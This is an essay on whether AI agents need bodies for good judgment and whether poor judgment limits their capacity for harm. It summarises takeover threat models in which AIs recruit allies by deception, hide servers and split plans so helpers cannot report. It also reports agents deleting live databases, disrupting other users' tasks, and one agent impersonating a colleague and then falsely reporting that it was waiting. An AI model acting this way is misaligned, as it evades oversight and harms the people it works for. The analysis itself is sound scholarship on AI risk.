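By Franklin's definition, a thermostat is also an autonomous agent. Coupling and a drive are therefore enough for a program to act in an environment, but they give it little sense of what matters there. Sumpy slept when the system was busy because its designers had decided that other users' work should come first.

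Someone could also widen the word "body" to cover software. An agent's body would then be the commands it can run, the information they return, and its limits of memory and permission. The wider definition has substance because what an agent can do affects what it needs to notice. Dreyfus himself wrote that a blind man's cane becomes part of how he reaches the world, and the access token that the PocketOS agent found extended its reach in a similar way. If this counts as a body, AI agents already have one, and the embodiment argument fails at premise 4. Otherwise, a defender of the argument has to explain what a living body would add to work done entirely on a computer.

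### An agent that earns money

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, make a more general case. By grounding they mean tying symbols in a consistent way to something outside the symbols, and by embodiment they mean being present in physical space. They define intelligence as four abilities and argue that none of them needs a body:

- **Motivation:** an agent must be able to rank situations as better or worse, which requires grounding.
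- **Prediction:** this requires neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text very well.
- **Understanding causes:** an agent must act and see what changes, but the environment can be digital if its rules are consistent.
- **Learning from experience:** an agent needs a way to value results and a way to improve, and reinforcement learning provides the second.

The answer depends largely on how intelligence is defined. Ma and Narayanan leave out the ability to form new goals, which they consider human and not essential to intelligence. They also do not list judging relevance as a separate ability. Dou and colleagues' trading algorithms assigned values to results, acted, and learned from what happened, but someone else had already chosen what they would observe and which actions they could take.

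Ma and Narayanan then imagine a language model that has to make a certain amount of money in a fixed time. It can browse the internet, keep files as memory and write its own tools. It might sell code fixes, process data for customers or charge for a small piece of software, and then do more of whatever earns most. A human helper sets the goal, transfers money, completes identity checks and gets past systems that block bots. The helper follows only direct instructions, and all the ideas must come from the model.

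This agent would rely on a good deal of human background knowledge. It would have learned from human writing that people pay for code fixes. The example therefore cannot show that a sense of relevance would develop from digital interaction alone. Relying on human knowledge does not undermine Ma and Narayanan's conclusion, however, since people also learn most of what they know about business from others.

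The helper is a bigger problem. When the helper moves money or passes identity checks, they mainly lend the agent a legal identity rather than judgment. But the agent may also ask the helper whether a customer's message sounds angry or an offer looks like a scam, and then it relies on judgment the helper developed growing up. A fair test would limit the helper to mechanical jobs.

Ma and Narayanan also make the agent's task easier by assuming that computing and energy cost it almost nothing, which removes what could be its largest expense. They further assume that someone has implemented it "optimally", but whether anyone can do so is part of the dispute. In the nearest real case, Anthropic's shop, results improved without the agent having a body, but people had to work out what it should check.

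### Having something at stake

Enactivists, who hold that thinking grows out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive, have a deeper objection to software agents. In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Johannes Jaeger and colleagues (2024) argue, roughly, that an algorithm can solve a problem only after someone has defined it, but that organisms face mostly undefined problems and must first pick out what is relevant, as even bacteria do. In their view, a living thing constantly rebuilds itself and will die if it stops, so some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. Sugar matters to a bacterium because the bacterium will fall apart without food. They conclude that no algorithm can completely capture how organisms pick out what is relevant.

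Nothing is good or bad for a language model in this sense. If a customer's database disappears, the model continues as before. An enactivist could say this is why agents shut down other people's programs to free a graphics card, and why the shopkeeping agent kept giving its stock away.

Ma and Narayanan reply that survival "is just a difficult and long-spanning goal". If organisms became intelligent because staying alive is hard, a sufficiently hard goal in a sufficiently complex digital environment could also produce intelligence. An enactivist would answer that an assigned goal is not the agent's own. That may be true, but it is unclear why a goal's origin should determine how well an agent pursues it. A hired accountant may care nothing for a client's company and still notice a suspicious invoice. He does have his fee and reputation at stake, but they are not what he is judging.

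Having something at stake is not enough to give a system a good sense of what matters. A bacterium's life depends on its judgments of relevance, but they cover very little beyond food and poison. The GitLab engineer had a job and colleagues to think of, and he still emptied the wrong server. In such cases, good judgment must come mostly from experience of the particular setting, which a system can acquire without being alive.

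The claim that relevance cannot be fully formalised also does not show how well an incomplete model will work, a weakness it shares with Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Jaeger and colleagues are probably right that somebody has to define a problem before an ordinary algorithm can solve it. But a trained model can turn a vague request into definite steps, often well and sometimes badly, and their argument sets no limit on how often it will succeed.

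A lack of stakes also makes it hard to explain the differences between models. In *ClashBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 deliberately interfered with other people's running tasks less than half as often as GPT-5.5 did, although neither had anything to lose. If training can change the rate that much, a lack of stakes cannot be the whole explanation, though it might still explain why no model's rate fell to zero.

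### Testing language models directly

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to turn the relevance problem into a test. Each model played a city guide and got ten facts, including that children were playing in the square, trains were running late, an apartment building might collapse at any moment and the mimosas were in bloom. A visitor wanted to go to the library, and the model had to decide which facts affected the route and suggest a way to go. The prompt then added that the path near the café was closed and that the visitor wanted to take a train to a museum afterwards.

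Oka ran the test five times on each of 13 models and scored the answers out of 60 on criteria such as selecting information, adapting to changes and explaining clearly. Several of the commercial models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, consistently scored high. Scores for the open models, all small, varied much more.

The best part of the test is that the plan changes, so a model has to revise an earlier judgment. Late trains do not matter to someone walking to the library, but they do once he wants to catch a train. Otherwise the test leaves out what Dreyfus thought was hard. His dilemma arises because nobody can list all the possibly relevant facts, whereas Oka's prompt lists ten, and a model can consider each in turn. The prompt also omits the library's location, so there is no correct route to compare with the answers. High scores show that a model can discuss relevance sensibly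 when someone has already gathered the facts. The agent in the *PRAXIS* retrieval task could probably have done the same with facts it was given, but it never looked for the two rules it needed.

A better test of Dreyfus's view would make the models find the relevant facts themselves. It would also compare two similar models, only one of which had learned in a robot.

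## Does causing great harm take as much judgment as doing useful work?

Until someone makes that comparison, a defender of the embodiment argument can still claim that agents without bodies are bad at judging what is relevant. But poor judgment makes an agent safe only if causing great harm takes good judgment, and there are reasons to think it often takes less judgment than useful work does.

### One success is enough

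An attacker can fail many times and still succeed. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 30 percent per attempt, ten attempts give 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. Useful work usually has to be right every time. An agent that gets each payment right 97 percent of the time will get ten in a row right only about 74 percent of the time.

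*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath et al., 2026) gives the example of a file server that builds file paths from what users type. An attacker needs only one place where the server fails to check the path, while a defender has to find and fix every such place while still letting people download files. A defender with a 90 percent chance of finding each of ten flaws will find all ten only 35 percent of the time.

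*Bank-World* (2026) had each model attempt 25 banking tasks eight times, and counted how many tasks it completed at least once and how many it completed every time. In one setting, Anthropic's Opus completed 17 tasks at least once but only 6 every time, while Google's Gemini completed 19 at least once and none every time. A bank would want Opus, but somebody who needed only one success would do slightly better with Gemini.

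The figure of 97 percent holds only if each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. If an agent always misreads some share q of situations, it can't succeed in more than 1 − q of them, however often it tries. For example, an agent that misreads half of all networks and succeeds in 60 percent of its attempts on the rest also averages 30 percent per attempt, but ten attempts at a network give it only a 50 percent chance of success.

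An agent that fails a task once tends to fail it again. Fithian found that when an AI system attempted the same task several times, it either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent. In *CWE-bench*, agents had to find and repair security flaws in real software without knowing what or where they were. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 64.2 percent of single attempts and solved 72.8 percent of the tasks at least once in four attempts. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 98 percent. It failed all four attempts on the other 68 of the 250 tasks, though some of those failures may have been refusals, because the scoring counted attempts blocked by a safety filter as failures.

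Agents also tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly when they carry out attacks. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai et al., 2026) tested how well agents spread through simulated company networks once they had a foothold. GPT-5.5 completed 31.7 percent of the tasks in an average run and 43.9 percent in at least one of three runs. If the runs had been independent, the second figure would have been 68 percent. An attacker can make up some of this shortfall by using several models, since they fail on different tasks. The best model in *CWE-bench* solved 198 of the 250 tasks at least once, and the three leading models together solved 226.

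Defenders also learn from failed attempts. If each failure halves the next attempt's chance of success, an attacker who starts at 30 percent has about a 49 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and a thousand more attempts would add almost nothing. Defenders would have learned a lot from Liu and colleagues' agents, which set off honeypots (decoy machines for catching intruders) and left other warning signs.

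Both limits protect a particular target much more than they protect everybody, because an attacker who doesn't care whom he hits can move on to another target, as criminals with cheap AI agents did in the autumn of 2026. An agent that misreads 95 percent of networks can still threaten the other 5 percent, which is 5,000 organisations out of 100,000.

Poor judgment does not prevent serious harm, and it is wrong to argue from embodiment that it does. A narrower version of the argument still holds, which is that if some goals require a background that an agent lacks, the agent may keep failing at them however often it tries. One such goal might be recognising the one document in a ministry's files that a spy was sent to find.

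### Long chains of steps

Five thousand break-ins would be very bad, but they would not end civilisation. Ending it would probably take a long campaign in which most steps had to work despite physical constraints and people's efforts to respond.

When one error ruins everything, an agent is less likely to succeed the more steps it has to take. If it gets each step right 98 percent of the time, it completes 32 steps about 52 percent of the time and 200 steps about 2 percent of the time. To have an even chance of completing 200 steps, it would need to get each step right 99.65 percent of the time.

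But agents notice some of their errors and repair them. Suppose an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors before they do lasting damage. It then completes N steps with probability (1 − e(1 − r))ᴺ. With errors on 2 percent of steps, this gives:

| Errors repaired | 32 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 2% |
| One in three | 65% | 7% |
| Five in six | 90% | 51% |
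| Nineteen in twenty | 97% | 82% |

Over a long campaign, repairing errors matters about as much as avoiding them. An agent that makes an error on 2 percent of its steps but repairs 95 percent of those errors does as well as one that makes an error on 0.1 percent of its steps and repairs none.

*When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents working on web tasks recovered without help from 66 of 201 errors, about one in three. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs involving several agents working together. In 72 percent of them, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model did the classifying. Because the sample contained only failures, it can't show how often agents catch a mistake in time to save a run.

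Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two things it saw along the way showed that something was wrong. A new employee might message the wrong person, but would be very unlikely to take a colleague's name to reach him.

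The table assumes that a step is equally hard wherever it comes in a task, but researchers disagree about this. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent's risk of failure stays constant for each minute the task would take a person. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he instead accepted a new analysis in which the risk falls as an agent gets further into a task. Long campaigns would then succeed more often than a constant risk predicts.

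Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the data cannot establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. Some tasks are harder for an agent than others that take people just as long. These harder tasks account for most of the early failures, so a curve averaged over all the tasks can suggest a falling risk even if the risk within each task is constant or rising.

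Zhao then gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple sums in which each sum used the previous result. When the task had 24 sums, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When it had 48, the model got the same first 24 right in 573 of 800. Most of the difference seems to have come from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A second small model also did worse on the early steps of longer tasks. If larger agents do the same, the table overstates their chance of success in long campaigns.

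An agent's success also depends on where it gets evidence of its errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without an outside check, and sometimes make it worse. Computers constantly provide such checks through error messages and failed logins, which helps explain how agents finish intrusions that take many hours. People provide them less reliably, since someone who has become suspicious of a message may hide it by answering politely and then call the police.

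### Could people recover?

NotPetya is the best evidence that digital harm can be severe and still survivable. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released this self-spreading program through Ukrainian accounting software, and it wiped computers around the world. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which it did in ten days while its staff handled much of the cargo by hand. A White House estimate put the total damage at about 10 billion dollars. The program had no judgment, which supports the view that causing great harm takes little judgment. But the ships, the ports and the people who knew how to run them were still there, so the company could rebuild its computer systems.

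Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a broader form of this optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate processes that move at different speeds. They expect people and organisations to stay in control during that time and to spend more of their work controlling AI. They recommend resilience to catastrophic risks, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

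AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of these steps, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without making sure its goals are acceptable.

Companies are slow to hand work to an agent partly because they need it to be right nearly every time. A criminal can keep trying until one attempt works, so harmful uses may spread well before useful ones. This is another reason to doubt that slow adoption will leave time to prepare. The case for resilience still holds, because backups and manual procedures help whatever caused the damage.

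### Acting through people and money

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and now works at Anthropic, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems could overpower humanity without having bodies. He supposes that they would want to, leaving aside why, and that each can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but no more.

Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would equal 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, for instance by trading, and buy more computers.

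Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the AIs, because they could recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment later. The allies would rent property and servers in their own names, so the authorities would have trouble finding the servers. The AIs could also appear to work normally for a company while using its servers for something else. From a safe base, they could develop weapons, build robots or take over other people's equipment. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and thinks we would be right to worry.

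Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also hold in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI far beyond human ability could act through people and money without a body. Their main claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is a prediction that people who build such AI will, by default, lose control of it. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* describes a fictional scenario from the book in which an AI tries many ways to gain power and eventually releases a contagious disease that seems mild.

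These arguments refute the view that a body matters because it can do physical work. Many people will do that work for money, often without asking many questions. The thieves who robbed Binance in October 2026 held sham job interviews while preparing the theft.

These arguments are much weaker against Dreyfus, who thought a body mattered because judgment came from it. Karnofsky supposes that the AIs can do anything a remote worker can, which assumes they have the judgment Dreyfus said they would lack. Yudkowsky and Soares's AI has that judgment by definition, because it is superhuman.

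An agent might get judgment as well as labor from the people it hires. An accountant, for example, can notice when something looks wrong. But the same judgment may lead the accountant to report a criminal plan. To prevent this, the agent could hide its purpose and give each helper a small piece of the work. Then no helper could tell whether the whole plan made sense, and the agent would have to judge that itself.

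Repeated attempts also make an agent more likely to be reported. If it approaches 200 people and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. One report might not stop it, since the police would have to take the report seriously and trace where it led. But a campaign that must stay secret fails once somebody notices it and understands what it is.

AI's ability to persuade people therefore matters a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that their predictions about persuasion and forecasting have failed or soon will.

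The other obstacle is physical. *Contra EY*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that even a brilliant AI would depend for a very long time on imperfect human hands for physical research. Thinking faster does not make a lab culture grow faster or a shipment arrive sooner, and the people who report the results make mistakes. Karnofsky answers that people will probably connect AI to robots and weapons themselves, because it will be profitable. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book treats whether a hostile AI would succeed as an open question, which seems right. Such a contest would differ from a chess game against a computer, to which people sometimes compare it, because people could try to switch the AI off or get help from others.

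So the embodiment argument fails if it claims that AI needs hands to cause great harm. If it claims that AI without a body lacks the necessary judgment, it holds for present agents, which correct too few of their errors to carry out a long secret campaign against people who respond. Whether it will hold for later agents depends on the kind of error. Training should make ordinary slips rarer. But an agent that misjudges people because it lacks some background may not recognise the mistake, and then practice in correcting errors won't help.

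A human partner can already supply the judgment that an AI lacks. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, people made only a handful of important decisions in each operation. Poor judgment in the AI doesn't prevent harm if a person makes those decisions and the AI does the work. This doesn't refute the embodiment argument, but only because that argument is limited to what an AI does by its own actions.

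### Damage that nobody intended

Poor judgment can also cause harm directly. The agents that deleted live databases knew how to run the commands but had too little sense of what other people would lose. A more capable agent with the same weakness could do more damage, and people would probably give it wider access because it was more useful.

Most such accidents do limited damage. Suppose agents run a million sessions a day, one in 100 does something it shouldn't, and one in 1,000 of those actions destroys something important. That makes ten serious losses a day. If they happen separately, each owner restores what he can and the rest of the economy carries on. An agent that has made a mistake also has no reason to defend it by hiding copies of itself or fighting the engineers, so the damage usually stops when somebody notices and cuts off its access, as eventually happened at Knight Capital.

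However, the losses may not be separate. Barr's warning about traders who rely on the same few models also applies to other organisations, and the tendency to repeat mistakes, which limits an attacker, makes accidents worse. If a model reliably misreads some unusual event, all its copies will misread it on the same day, including those that look after the backups. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The crash was accidental and involved no AI agent. Most organisations recovered within days, partly because technicians could still work on the machines by hand and the people running other systems had not made the same mistake.

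Accidents of this kind could become much larger than any that agents have caused so far, perhaps as large as NotPetya. To do far more harm than that, they would have to damage something that people cannot restore. When the radar at Thule mistook the moon for a missile attack, the decision to respond rested with officers who knew that Khrushchev was in New York. An agent with authority over weapons could cause harm on that scale by misreading a single situation, without a long campaign, money or allies. Bishop has a similar fear about machines that choose their own targets.

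Although people can prevent that kind of catastrophe by refusing to give an agent the authority, the agent does not need goals of its own to cause one, so premise 1 of the embodiment argument is false. Someone can accept the remaining claim, that an AI without a sense of what matters is unlikely to plan and carry out a conquest, and still think it very dangerous to put such an AI in charge of anything important. If premise 3 is also true, training will not fix the AI's poor judgment, so people who accept the embodiment argument have more reason than their opponents to keep AI agents away from weapons and power grids.
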